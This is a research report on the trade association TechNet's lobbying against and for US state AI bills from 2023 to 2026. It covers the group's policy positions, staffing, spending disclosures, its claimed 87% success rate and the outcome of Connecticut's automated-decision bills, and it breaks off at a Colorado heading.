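# TechNet's state lobbying on AI bills, 2023–2025

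## What is TechNet, and what did it want from state AI bills?

TechNet is a trade association of US technology companies, which pay it to lobby for their shared interests. It lobbies in Washington and runs what it calls its 50-state program, in which each staff lobbyist covers a region of several states. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of AI bills before state legislatures grew from hundreds to more than a thousand, while Congress passed no general AI law. In *As states take on AI, tech's top lobbyist fights back*, Albergotti (2024) placed TechNet among the groups leading the industry's state lobbying.

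Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Snap were members of TechNet by July 2023, according to Axios' *TechNet launches $25M AI education campaign* (2023). In May 2024 Albergotti named OpenAI, Apple and the venture capital firm Sequoia as members. TechNet also announced Anthropic as a member, and the model builder Cohere and the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs joined in October 2024. According to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024), companies join such groups for support in legislatures and to fight off bills they dislike. TechNet's members therefore include companies that state AI bills would regulate, though membership does not show that a company backed any particular position.

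Linda Moore, TechNet's president and chief executive, had run the association for ten years by May 2024 and still ran it in 2026. She presents it as a voice for small companies as much as for large ones. In its *2026 State Policy Principles* (2026), which sets out what it asks of state lawmakers, TechNet reported more than 100 member businesses, "ranging from startups to the most iconic companies on the planet." It listed nine offices outside Washington, seven of them in state capitals.

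### The bills

Trackers disagree about what counts as an AI bill, but all their totals rose steeply. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, counted 191 state bills in 2023 and almost 700 in 2024, of which 113 became law. Moore told Albergotti in May 2024 that TechNet was tracking over 420. In Route Fifty's *State interest in AI regulations unlikely to die down soon, expert says*, an official of the National Conference of State Legislatures said that around 1,000 were filed and 100 enacted in 2025. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, put the 2026 total above 1,500.

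Many of these bills placed no requirements on TechNet's members. Moore said that a lot of the 420 dealt with government's own use of AI or set up study committees. Deepfakes, meaning fake but realistic images, video or audio, accounted for 111 bills in 2024, more than any other category in Consumer Reports' *CR AI Policy Tracker* (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) counted 210 bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, leaving out those that mention AI in passing, update criminal codes or create task forces. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted more broadly, and according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), its total for bills on the private sector rose nearly sevenfold, from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025.

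Automated-decision bills, one of the two kinds that matter most here, regulate AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, usually to prevent discrimination. The Future of Privacy Forum's *U.S. Legislation Report* describes a common design in which the developer that builds the system and the deployer that uses it on people both have duties, the people affected have rights, and the state attorney general enforces the law. A typical duty is the impact assessment, in which a company examines and records how a system could harm people subject to its decisions. Colorado enacted the first comprehensive law of this kind in 2024.

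Frontier-model bills place safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Examples include California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act. A proposal by Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, for example, would make AI companies publish their safety protocols. It would also require them to report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

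Lobbyists can start work before a bill is written. Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) reported that about 90 legislators and staff from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks to draft a common template for AI bills. Moore said that by 2024 her staff had worked for two years with James Maroney, the Connecticut senator who helped lead that effort. David Edmonson, who ran TechNet's state policy, told Pluribus News that the association was meeting with bill sponsors.

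Once a sponsor files the bill, a committee takes written comments and testimony, and much of the rewording happens at this stage. Another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), has published examples of its lobbying at later stages. Its *Artificial Intelligence 2025 State Landscape* (2025) describes working with New Hampshire's legislative leaders to remove a right to sue from a chatbot bill. In New York, CCIA wrote to legislative leaders, who influence which bills reach a floor vote, and then asked the governor for a veto. A legislature can also amend or delay a signed law before it takes effect. CCIA testified on AI bills in Colorado's special session of August 2025, more than a year after that state's AI law passed.

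### What TechNet supports and opposes

TechNet's requests are easiest to see by setting the AI chapter of TechNet's *2024 State Policy Principles* (2024) beside the 2026 one.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that justify restrictions | Clearly demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm in a specific use | Specific outcomes involving national security or loss of life or liberty |
| Automated decisions | Rules for high-risk uses only, including those with "legal effects", and only where the decision is fully automated | Rules for high-risk uses only, where an adverse decision is fully automated; no mention of legal effects |
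| Opt-outs and appeals | No stated position | Against opt-out requirements, and against broad appeal rights that conflict with practical realities |
| Liability | Damages for demonstrated harm only | The same, and none for unforeseen uses or later modifications |
| Chatbots | Clear identification | Disclosure according to risk |
| Outside audits | Against mandates | Against mandates |
| Private lawsuits | Against | Against |

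In both years TechNet wanted privacy law to come before AI law, opposed any public registry of AI systems, and asked states to use their existing legal protections before writing new ones. It also supported separate duties for developers and deployers, protection from penalties for companies that test their systems, and reliance on national and international technical standards. By 2026 it also favoured AI task forces with "robust industry participation."

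The changes mostly narrow what TechNet would accept. Read literally, the 2026 text leaves little room for restrictions on hiring software, because a rejected job applicant does not lose life or liberty. The words "legal effects" had given lawmakers an opening in 2024. Both versions also limit the rules to fully automated decisions. That condition matters at least as much, because an employer whose manager signs off on the software's ranking could fall outside the rules altogether. The new line on appeals also limits the individual rights that automated-decision bills commonly contain. These are published opening positions, and TechNet's lobbyists may have settled for less in particular states.

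TechNet will accept some AI bills. Moore told Albergotti that it was "very much supportive" of work on deepfakes, impersonation and sexually explicit material, especially where minors are involved. In September 2024 it endorsed seven federal bills, Axios reported, most of them on research, education and the workforce. One was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires social media sites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a notice. In its 2026 principles, TechNet supports state penalties for people who make and share such images but urges states not to duplicate the federal act. For election deepfakes, it wants the candidate or sponsor to have the duty to disclose. For digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, it wants users who knowingly spread unauthorised copies to be liable, and it opposes a removal system and a new property right.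 TechNet's support therefore depends on the law punishing the person who misuses a tool and not the company that made it.

### Patchwork and small firms

TechNet makes two arguments against broad state bills. The first is that they create a "patchwork," the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must follow at the same time. In December 2025 TechNet complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, "creating a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements." Only about a tenth of those bills passed, and the rest bind nobody.

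Better evidence would be two laws that a company cannot obey together. CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, came close to an example at a panel in December 2026, according to Keith. He cited laws that require websites to verify age while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. That difficulty is real, but it comes from online safety law. Engine makes the more modest point that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

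State legislators replied that they were already coordinating. Pluribus News reported that their working group grew to more than 200 participants from 45 states and that one of its aims was to agree on common definitions. Axios' *Notes from inside the policy patchwork* (2024) reported that some companies found the state-by-state system less difficult than they had expected. In the same article, Keir Lamont of the Future of Privacy Forum said most companies could build one compliance operation to cover the variations among state privacy laws. Kak and Myers-West, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, went further and called the patchwork claim "not grounded in fact." That seems too strong, because the common template did not produce uniform laws, and by 2026, according to Engine, legislatures had turned from broad frameworks to narrower rules for particular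 products.

The other argument is about small firms. Moore told Albergotti that a large company could probably handle the reporting requirements in these bills, while "for a small company, it would drive them out of business." TechNet's evidence for this is thin. In June 2025 it cited a paper from January 2023, older than most of the bills in dispute. Later that year, TechNet's *Get the Facts*, a sheet on the need for a national standard, relied on the US Chamber of Commerce, which was lobbying for the same outcome. The general point is still fair, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) granted that a single federal rule would spare startups high compliance costs.

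The strength of the small-firm argument depends on the bill. Lawmakers can write a frontier-model bill to leave small firms out, as New York did. Its amended RAISE Act defines a large frontier developer by a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026). CCIA even faulted California's SB 53, a 2025 frontier-model law, for concentrating on large developers when small companies can also build risky models. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the small-firm argument. The worry about cost has more force against automated-decision bills, since a deployer can be any business that buys a screening tool.

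Maroney answered that building products right the first time is cheaper for companies in the long run, but he also gave no figure. Consumer groups worried instead that the bills would end up too weak. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) warned of overbroad exemptions and affirmative defenses, and wanted people to be able to sue. In its 2026 principles, TechNet asks for affirmative defenses and opposes private suits.

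### Federal preemption

TechNet would prefer to solve both problems through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 TechNet supported a proposed ten-year moratorium in Congress's budget bill on enforcing state AI laws. Its *Get the Facts* of June 2025 described the moratorium as a "pause" on laws about AI model development that would still let states enforce protections on child safety, privacy and discrimination.

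Opponents read the proposal much more broadly. The chairs of the Massachusetts Joint Committee on Advanced Information Technology, the Internet and Cybersecurity (2025) quoted language that would bar states from enforcing "any law or regulation" of the kind it covered. Forty state attorneys general warned of harm to hundreds of existing and pending laws, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The wording mattered for automated-decision laws, which protect against discrimination and also regulate AI. TechNet's description left it unclear whether states could still enforce them.

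TechNet also claimed that the public wanted the pause, citing its own poll with Morning Consult, in which 76% of voters supported a single national standard. But a pause would not itself create one. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, a reply to preemption's advocates on a New York state senator's web page, made this objection and argued that the real alternative to a patchwork of state laws was almost no lasting federal AI law.

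TechNet applauded when Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a compromise version of the moratorium. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on July 1, 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. That December, TechNet called an executive order by President Trump "an important step." The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026, TechNet asked Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a national framework centred on high-risk uses and national security. It welcomed a bipartisan House draft in June 2026 without endorsing it. By November, a sponsor of the leading House bill was rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive, which would leave companies facing some of the differences between state laws that TechNet objects to.

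### AI for America

TechNet also tried to shape opinion outside the legislatures. On July 24, 2023, it announced that it would spend $25 million on AI for America, a public affairs initiative to promote the benefits of AI through advertising, events and coalition-building. Moore complained that public discussion had dwelt too much on "hypotheticals."

The first advertisements ran in Washington in December 2023, as part of what TechNet called a six-figure campaign. Early in 2024 TechNet expanded the advertising to California, Colorado, Florida and New York, and Moore said it had picked markets in states that were then considering AI legislation. The $25 million is the announced size of a national campaign, so it doesn't show how much TechNet spent on state lobbying. When Albergotti asked whether the flood of state bills meant that lawmakers had not been receptive, Moore said the initiative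 was "just one part of it."

### Other industry groups in the states

TechNet was one of several associations working on these bills.

- CCIA represents communications and technology firms. It recorded comments, testimony or letters on AI bills in 12 states by late August 2025, which sits awkwardly with Moore's claim that TechNet has the industry's only 50-state program.
- NetChoice is an association of online businesses that often challenges state internet laws in court.
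- Chamber of Progress is a technology industry group that presents itself as centre-left.
- BSA, the software alliance, goes further than TechNet's principles on one point: it has called for laws that require impact assessments for consequential decisions, as BSA's *2025 State AI Wave Building After 700 Bills in 2024* explains.
- The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents the consumer electronics industry.
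- The State Privacy and Security Coalition brings together companies and trade associations from several industries on state privacy and security bills.
- State chambers of commerce speak for local employers, many of them possible deployers.

These groups took similar positions, but that alone does not make them a coalition. TechNet and NetChoice both appear on the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*, which is a federal plan. None of the other groups above is on the list. CCIA joined a letter led by Chamber of Progress against two Massachusetts bills on digital likenesses. It also joined coalition letters on three California bills, but CCIA does not name the other signatories in its account of those letters, so it is unclear from that account whether TechNet signed them.

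## How much did TechNet's state operation grow, and what did it spend?

TechNet had lobbyists covering every state before AI bills became common, and it expanded that network only slightly as the bills multiplied. Between late 2023 and the end of 2025, it added one region and one executive director to run it. Its spending is harder to establish because states require different kinds of disclosure, and no TechNet total was found for California, New York, Colorado or Connecticut.

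### Staff and regions

When TechNet hired Chris Gilrein in Boston during the pandemic, his territory ran from Maine to Virginia. In July 2022 TechNet made the part of that territory south of New York a seventh region and put Margaret Durkin, based in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, in charge of it.

According to TechNet, the same seven regions were in place in late 2023. California, Colorado and Texas each had a resident executive director. Gilrein covered New York and Connecticut from Boston, and Durkin covered Virginia from Harrisburg. TechNet announced many appointments over the next two and a half years, but most filled vacancies.

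| Start | Appointment | New post? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Renzo Soto, Texas and the Southeast | No, replaced Servando Esparza |
| November 2023 | Jose Torres, deputy in Sacramento | No, Lia Nitake had held the post |
| 2024 | Rose Feliciano, Northwest | No, replaced Ashley Sutton |
| December 2024 | Katie Kelly, Florida and the Southeast | Yes, with an eighth region |
| March 2025 | Robert Boykin, California and the Southwest | No, replaced Dylan Hoffman |
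| 2025 | Andrew Wood, Colorado and the Central US | No, replaced Ruthie Barko |
| 2026 | Robyn Hines, strategic affairs in California | Yes |
| 2026 | Ninia Linero, Illinois and the Midwest | No, replaced Tyler Diers |

Torres's arrival did put a second lobbyist back in Sacramento, but TechNet had first announced a deputy there during the pandemic.

Kelly's appointment changed coverage in Florida and other states, because TechNet redrew its regions. She took over four states from the Austin office and two from Chicago. TechNet also moved New Mexico and Utah out of the California region, which left the Sacramento office with California, Arizona, Nevada and Hawaii. The average number of states per director fell from about seven to about six.

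Three of the seven directors TechNet had in late 2023 had left by the end of 2025, including the heads of the California and Colorado regions. Their successors brought their own contacts. Boykin had worked for the California State Assembly for more than ten years, according to TechNet, and Wood came from a Denver contract lobbying firm. Hines, whom TechNet described as its first California director of strategic affairs, became the third member of its Sacramento team. She had run Microsoft's state and local government affairs in California and 18 other states.

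TechNet's income grew much faster than its state staff. Siviq's *Technology Network*, which reproduces the association's federal tax data under its legal name, shows revenue rising from $4.3 million in 2020 to $10.4 million in 2022 and $15.8 million in 2024. In 2024, TechNet paid $4.4 million, more than a quarter of its expenses, to three Washington firms for public relations and communications work, though one of them also did advocacy. The data do not show how much of that money went to the AI for America campaign.

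### Routine work

Most of the work is tracking bills and telling members about them. TechNet was following more than 2,600 state bills on all subjects in March 2025, and later that year it put the number at nearly 3,300. It says it "engaged" on 808 in 2025, or roughly a quarter of those it tracked. According to TechNet, its executive directors hold regular regional committee meetings where member companies discuss strategy, and they email updates on important bills between meetings.

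In September 2023, Bordelon reported in Politico that technology lobbyists were talking to interested legislators in New York, Massachusetts and Illinois before AI bills had been introduced there. They were also in frequent contact with the Connecticut senator preparing that state's main AI bill. Bordelon was describing the industry as a whole, but TechNet's early work with James Maroney is consistent with that account.

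One lobbyist may have to speak on many bills in a day. On July 2, 2024, Hoffman testified on eight California bills at judiciary and privacy committee hearings, according to CalMatters' *Tech Net*, a record of the association's testimony and positions. One concerned data from people's brains and nervous systems, and another set standards for government purchases of automated decision systems. Jason Schmelzer, who does not appear in the association's staff notices, spoke for TechNet on a ninth bill.

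TechNet also briefs legislators when no particular bill is at issue. In October 2025, Soto gave New Mexico lawmakers a TechNet slide presentation titled *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*. It opened with useful applications of AI, including a disaster-assessment tool from Google's parent company and a traffic system built on an Amazon service. It also restated some of TechNet's published principles.

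The rest surveyed other states' laws. Soto cited Utah's programme for testing AI products under relaxed rules and a Nebraska law that stops health insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying care. Soto turned last to Colorado's broad automated-decision law, calling it an "untested framework" whose start date the legislature had already postponed, and added that similar bills in four other states had not become law. The facts were accurate, but the selection favoured narrow laws, and a survey like this may be the main comparison that legislators with few staff see.

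Travel and hospitality give TechNet's member companies direct access to legislators. In November 2023 TechNet took five Washington State representatives on a three-day tour of Google, Apple and eBay, according to Sutton's monthly report to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission. The itemised costs came to about $25,000, some of it for guests not named in the report. One dinner cost $255.51 per person. The following week four Washington legislators travelled to TechNet's State Policy Conference in Austin, and member companies again shared the costs. In July 2024 TechNet paid for an event at a Baltimore steakhouse and invited two Maryland legislative committees, according to the Maryland State Ethics Commission (2024).

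TechNet also has political action committees, which raise money for candidates. Transparency USA's *Technology Network (Technet) California PAC* lists $46,583 in contributions to the California committee and $32,136 in spending, though the period these totals cover is unclear. Google and Amazon were the largest donors. These sums are small for California politics and separate from lobbying expenses.

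### What the state filings show

The figures below cover lobbying on every subject, so none of them is a measure of spending on AI.

| State | TechNet staff | Contract lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Colorado, Connecticut | No total found for 2023–2025 | No total found for 2023–2025 |
| Texas | TechNet's entry not found | TechNet's entry not found |
| Virginia | Durkin registered in 2024 and 2025; no amount found | One registered on December 29, 2025; no amount found |
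| Maryland | No amount found | One registered for January to October 2024; no amount found |
| Washington | About $41,100 over five months of 2023 | $4,583.33 a month |
| Wisconsin | $672.35 in 2023; $215.38 in the first half of 2024; $906.56 in 2025 | None listed in 2025 |

This report lacks TechNet's spending totals for most of the states where it fought the best-known AI bills, but that does not mean TechNet failed to report them.

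The clearest record of what TechNet pays a contract lobbyist comes from Washington State, where it agreed to pay Palattao Burnes Strategies $4,583.33 a month, or $55,000 over a full year, according to the firm's registration with the Washington Public Disclosure Commission. The records for staff are less consistent. Sutton declared pay of $24,000 a year in her registration with the commission, but monthly reports that appear to be hers add up to about $41,100 for just five months of 2023 (January, February, April, August and November). The monthly amount peaked at $11,623 in April and fell to $4,359 in August, when the legislature was out of session.

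Virginia's records identify lobbyists but give no spending amounts for TechNet. The Virginia Public Access Project's *TechNet* page lists only Durkin under a registration from May 2024. The project later added Melissa Assalone of The 51 Group, an outside lobbyist who registered at the very end of 2025. In Maryland, TechNet had hired an outside firm by January 2024, but the Maryland State Ethics Commission registration lists data privacy as the only subject.

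Even if every state's figure were available, adding them together would be meaningless because the states have different reporting rules. The FPPC, California's political ethics regulator, requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report nearly all their other payments to influence decisions too. The Texas Ethics Commission (2025) publishes each lobbyist's pay only as a range. According to the Connecticut Office of State Ethics, spending of $3,000 a year triggers registration there, so an effort as small as TechNet's in Wisconsin could go unrecorded. The *2024 Connecticut General Statutes* (Justia, 2024) also let employers report only a share of a person's pay if lobbying is incidental to the job.

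Some money also appears in two filings. Google told the Washington Public Disclosure Commission that it had paid TechNet $9,474 for the Silicon Valley tour, and Sutton's report itemised the same trip and Google's contributions to it. Google listed the subject as "Artificial Intelligence" and included all five touring legislators among the people it named. TechNet listed the subject as "Technology Issues", so anyone searching its filings for AI would miss the trip.

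TechNet's member companies report their own lobbying separately from TechNet's. Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 lobbying in California on technology budgets and generative AI, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). In 2024, it spent $10 million to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 in 2024 and more than $155,000 in 2025, and Anthropic spent more than $200,000 in 2025. A legislator might hear from both TechNet and several of its members about the same bill.

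Federal tax data give a rough idea of the state program's scale. Five regional directors and David Edmonson, who manages them, received about $1.56 million in total compensation in 2024. Including the remaining directors and the deputy would raise the cost, although not all of their time went on lobbying. TechNet also reported $1.98 million in fees for outside lobbying services, without separating federal from state work. The only five contractors paid more than $100,000 that year all had Washington, DC addresses, so no firm based in a state capital received more than that amount. The state program ran mainly on salaried staff, with modest contracts in selected capitals.

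### Eight hours in Wisconsin

TechNet's coverage of all 50 states can be thin in the less active ones. In Wisconsin, it reported spending $906.56 on lobbying in all of 2025, according to the Wisconsin Ethics Commission's *TechNet*. That sum covered five hours of communicating with officials and three hours of other work, all in the first half of the year.

Diers, who covered six states from Chicago, was TechNet's only authorised lobbyist in Wisconsin that year. The reported cost comes to $113.32 an hour. Diers's total compensation in 2024 was $235,671, or $113.30 an hour over a standard working year of 2,080 hours. The match suggests that TechNet calculated the reported cost by multiplying his hourly compensation by eight hours, which is about 0.4% of his working year.

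Not all of that small sum was for AI. TechNet divided its effort among six bills, which made up four proposals because two had a version in each chamber. The proposal closest to AI concerned images depicting nudity. Its two versions accounted for 44% of the effort, or about $400 and three and a half hours, and TechNet took no position for or against it. The other three proposals dealt with online content, telehealth and delivery drivers.

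TechNet's effort in Wisconsin had not grown much either. In the 18 months from January 2023, the Wisconsin Ethics Commission recorded $887.73 in spending and nine and a half hours of lobbying by TechNet, and listed no AI bills. In February 2026 TechNet registered against a bill on AI systems that simulate humanlike relationships with children. Wisconsin was not a major battleground for AI legislation, so these figures can't be generalized to California or Colorado. But they do show that TechNet may report little more than a day of lobbying a year in a state with an assigned director.

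### The 87% success rate

TechNet says its state team engaged on 775 bills in 45 states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico in 2024, and that its position "prevailed 87 percent of the time." It claimed the same rate for 808 bills across all 50 states in 2025. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* gave a rate of 92% for 634 bills in 2022. I found no figure for 2023.

These percentages cover every subject on which TechNet lobbies, from taxation to self-driving cars. TechNet does not define "prevailing" where it gives them, and on the 2022 page it wrote "success rate" instead. Either a bill's death or an amendment that left most of the bill intact could count as a win. It is also unclear what counts as engaging. In Wisconsin in 2025, TechNet registered support for both versions of the delivery-driver bill but said it did not intend to contact officials about either.

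TechNet's 87% success rate is not by itself evidence of influence. About 90% of the roughly 1,000 AI bills filed in 2025 did not become law that year, so TechNet could have opposed every one, done nothing else, and still claimed to prevail about 90% of the time.

But TechNet also supports bills, which makes a high win rate harder to reach by luck. Suppose that 90% of bills fail whatever TechNet does, and that it wins when a bill it opposes fails or a bill it supports passes. To reach an 87% win rate by luck alone, it would have to oppose about 96% of the bills it engages on. If it opposed 60% and supported 40%, it would win only 58% of the time by luck.

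TechNet's positions appear more mixed than 96% opposition. Of the ten California bills from 2024 that CalMatters shows, it opposed six and supported four. Ten bills from one state are a poor sample, and California may pass a larger share of its bills than other states. Still, if the national mix is similar, the 87% needs another explanation. TechNet may influence outcomes, support bills that are already likely to pass, or count partial concessions as wins.

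The number of laws passed supports the same conclusion. CSMaP's *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from a research centre at New York University, counted 238 technology bills passed in 46 states in 2024. TechNet's 87% figure implies only about 100 losses that year. If TechNet's count covers the same laws, it must have supported, stayed out of or claimed some success on more than half of them.

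The comparison with AI bills has another weakness. TechNet probably engages on bills that have a real chance of passing, which fail less often than average. If so, stopping 87% of them would be harder than the overall failure rate suggests. Determining how often TechNet changed an outcome would require a list of the 808 bills with its original position, any changes it won and the final result. The 87% figure also doesn't separate AI bills from the rest.

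## What happened to the bills in Connecticut, Colorado, Virginia and Texas?

Automated-decision bills failed twice in Connecticut and once in Virginia, became law in Colorado, and passed in Texas only after lawmakers removed most of the duties on private companies. TechNet's lobbying is documented in Connecticut and Colorado, but a search found no TechNet testimony, letter or statement on the Virginia and Texas bills themselves. The governor's opposition is the best-supported explanation for the failures in Connecticut and Virginia, and many groups other than TechNet were lobbying those governors.

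### Connecticut, 2024

Senator James Maroney's SB 2 applied to AI that made, or was a "controlling factor" in, a decision about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, health care, insurance or legal services. Developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

The Connecticut Business and Industry Association's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) describes what this meant for an employer. Before using a high-risk tool, the employer would have to write a risk management policy based on a framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. It would also have to keep an impact assessment current while it used the tool and post a public statement about its high-risk systems. If it discovered that the tool had discriminated, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general.

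The bill already contained several provisions that companies usually ask for. Only the attorney general could enforce these duties, and during the first year companies would have 60 days to fix a violation. A company that met the bill's requirements would also be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

Chris Gilrein, TechNet's director for the Northeast, had served on the state working group that preceded the bill. At the hearing on February 29, 2024, he asked the committee to hold the first seven sections, which contained all these duties, until the next session. He said the sections were "far more extensive" than the group's recommendations and that federal agencies were already working on the same problems under a White House executive order.

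CBIA also reported that the group had reached no consensus on regulating the private sector, which supports his first reason. His second reason looks weaker in hindsight because President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so Connecticut would have been waiting for a federal process that was about to end.

Other groups opposed the same sections. The State Privacy and Security Coalition wanted the bill to follow the working group more closely, and CBIA warned that it "could chill AI innovation in our state." The state's hospitals also raised concerns in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *SB 2, An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). CBIA supported the bill's spending on AI training, some of which came from industry's collaboration with the working group.

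When Albergotti asked Linda Moore that spring whether the bill was relatively good, she said it had "a lot of merit to it" and called Maroney "a very thoughtful and effective policymaker." She also said that it could be improved and that governors were wary of being first. Her praise is hard to reconcile with Gilrein's request to hold the bill's central sections.

Amendments might explain the difference, but at least one went against TechNet's published preference for covering only fully automated decisions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage*, the bill came to cover AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which is normally an easier standard to meet than a controlling factor. Moore may simply have been maintaining a good relationship with a senator whose bill the governor already opposed.

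The Senate passed SB 2 on April 24 by 24 votes to 12, along party lines. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reported that a proposed compromise had failed to satisfy Governor Ned Lamont two days earlier. Lamont then told reporters that he would veto the bill. Shortly afterwards, according to CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), it was decided not to bring the bill to a House vote, and it died when the session ended on May 8.

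Lamont did not veto the bill, which never reached him, although some later reports say he did, including *Tech industry, governor oppose Connecticut AI bias proposal despite changes* (Miller, 2025). The timing still suggests that the bill failed most immediately because he threatened to veto it. It is less clear why he opposed it. Moore told Albergotti that the governors of Connecticut and Colorado were hearing from worried startups, so TechNet was at most one of several influences.

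### Connecticut, 2025

Maroney proposed a new SB 2 in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum told the committee that it was "significantly more expansive" than the version the Senate had passed. The Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information complained that Maroney had weakened consumer protections to spare businesses. Both could be right, because the new bill covered more kinds of technology but required less public disclosure.

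Gilrein testified against the bill on February 26. Miller reported that he objected to "forcing the disclosure of proprietary information" and to public reports that would burden companies while telling consumers little. He also asked the state to rely on existing laws. These objections were general, and Maroney pressed nearly every witness that day for specific problems with the definitions and enforcement.

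The committee's summary of the testimony, Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), shows how many others wanted changes:

- Chamber of Progress estimated compliance costs in the state at about $224 million.
- The State Privacy and Security Coalition wanted the rules to cover only decisions that no human reviews, which is close to TechNet's own published position.
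- Four hospital organisations asked for an exemption for health care, and the Connecticut Bankers Association asked for one for regulated banks.
- CBIA and a regional chamber of commerce wanted small businesses exempted.

The industry was divided. Workday, which sells human resources software, supported the bill's framework but requested amendments, and BSA supported its use of impact assessments. Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, worried that exemptions would let companies avoid the bill altogether. TechNet does not appear in the summary even though Gilrein testified, so a group's absence from such a document doesn't prove that it was not involved.

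Lamont's administration opposed the bill's regulatory sections for reasons close to TechNet's. His economic development commissioner, Daniel O'Keefe, said that existing discrimination law was sufficient and that regulating early carried its own risks. But Lamont's alternative, SB 1249, conflicted with TechNet's opposition to private lawsuits over AI. It would have made clear that using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim under the state's unfair trade law, which lets individuals sue.

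Before passing the bill in May, the Senate removed most of what the industry had attacked. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025) lists the deletions, including the duty of reasonable care, the separate provisions for developers and deployers, and the rules on general-purpose AI and synthetic content. Maroney's announcement, *Senator Maroney Leads Senate Passage of Artificial Intelligence Bill* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2025), describes a bill about transparency, workforce training and intimate images made without consent.

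The bill kept some individual rights. A company would have had to tell people before a high-risk system helped make an important decision about them. If the decision went against them, the company would have had to give the main reasons and let them correct wrong data and appeal on that basis. The bill protected trade secrets, and only the attorney general could have enforced these rules.

The amendment gave TechNet much of what it wanted, but other groups could say the same. For example, the Senate removed health care and private insurance from the list of important decisions after hospitals and insurers had each argued that their industry needed different treatment. No source identifies who persuaded the Senate to make each cut.

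Even the reduced bill did not satisfy Lamont. News 12 Connecticut's *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them* reported that it would have difficulty becoming law, and the House adjourned without voting on it. The bill failed even after the duties that TechNet opposed were removed, which suggests that Lamont's objection to new AI regulation mattered more than any one group's complaints.

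The effect of federal policy is harder to judge. Trump's retreat from AI regulation gave opponents an argument for waiting, but the bill's supporters thought it made state action more urgent. Senate President Martin Looney warned that "the window is closing on us," and Majority Leader Bob Duff compared the absence of federal rules to the Wild West.

### Connecticut, 2026

Connecticut finally passed a broad AI law in 2026. SB 5 cleared the Senate by 32 votes to 4 and the House by 131 to 17, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Lamont signed it in May.

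The new law's automated-decision rules cover only employment. The *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) of the Connecticut General Assembly's General Law Committee describes the committee's version, which required employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in hiring, firing or discipline. It also let companies cite anti-bias testing in their defence against discrimination claims. That version did not require impact assessments, which the Connecticut AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, wanted to add. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) describes further rules on AI companions (chatbots that simulate relationships) and on frontier models.

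A search found no TechNet position on SB 5. The committee's report lists NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and CCIA as opponents and does not mention TechNet, but this is weak evidence that TechNet stayed out, because the committee also omitted Gilrein in 2025. NetChoice (2026) asked Lamont on May 6 to veto the bill, but he did not.

CBIA claimed some credit for the final text. In CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026), its vice president said it had worked "to narrow, clarify, or limit provisions" throughout the process. That is plausible, but CBIA was describing its own success, and it still had serious concerns about the result. A simpler explanation for the bill's passage is that Maroney had dropped the broad duties Lamont resisted and added protections for children using chatbots, which are easier to support. TechNet had opposed the broad duties since 2024,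 so it may have contributed to the narrowing without being the main reason for it.

Federal pressure did not stop the law either. In June 2026, the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to. New AI-related consumer rights were due to begin in Connecticut on October 1, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026).

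The sponsors of SB 5 want stricter safety requirements for developers. In July, Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) called the bill "solid" and urged the 2027 legislature to adopt such requirements. They also accused technology executives of giving Trump hundreds of millions of dollars in "feudal tributes," but did not single out TechNet or its work in Hartford.

### Colorado

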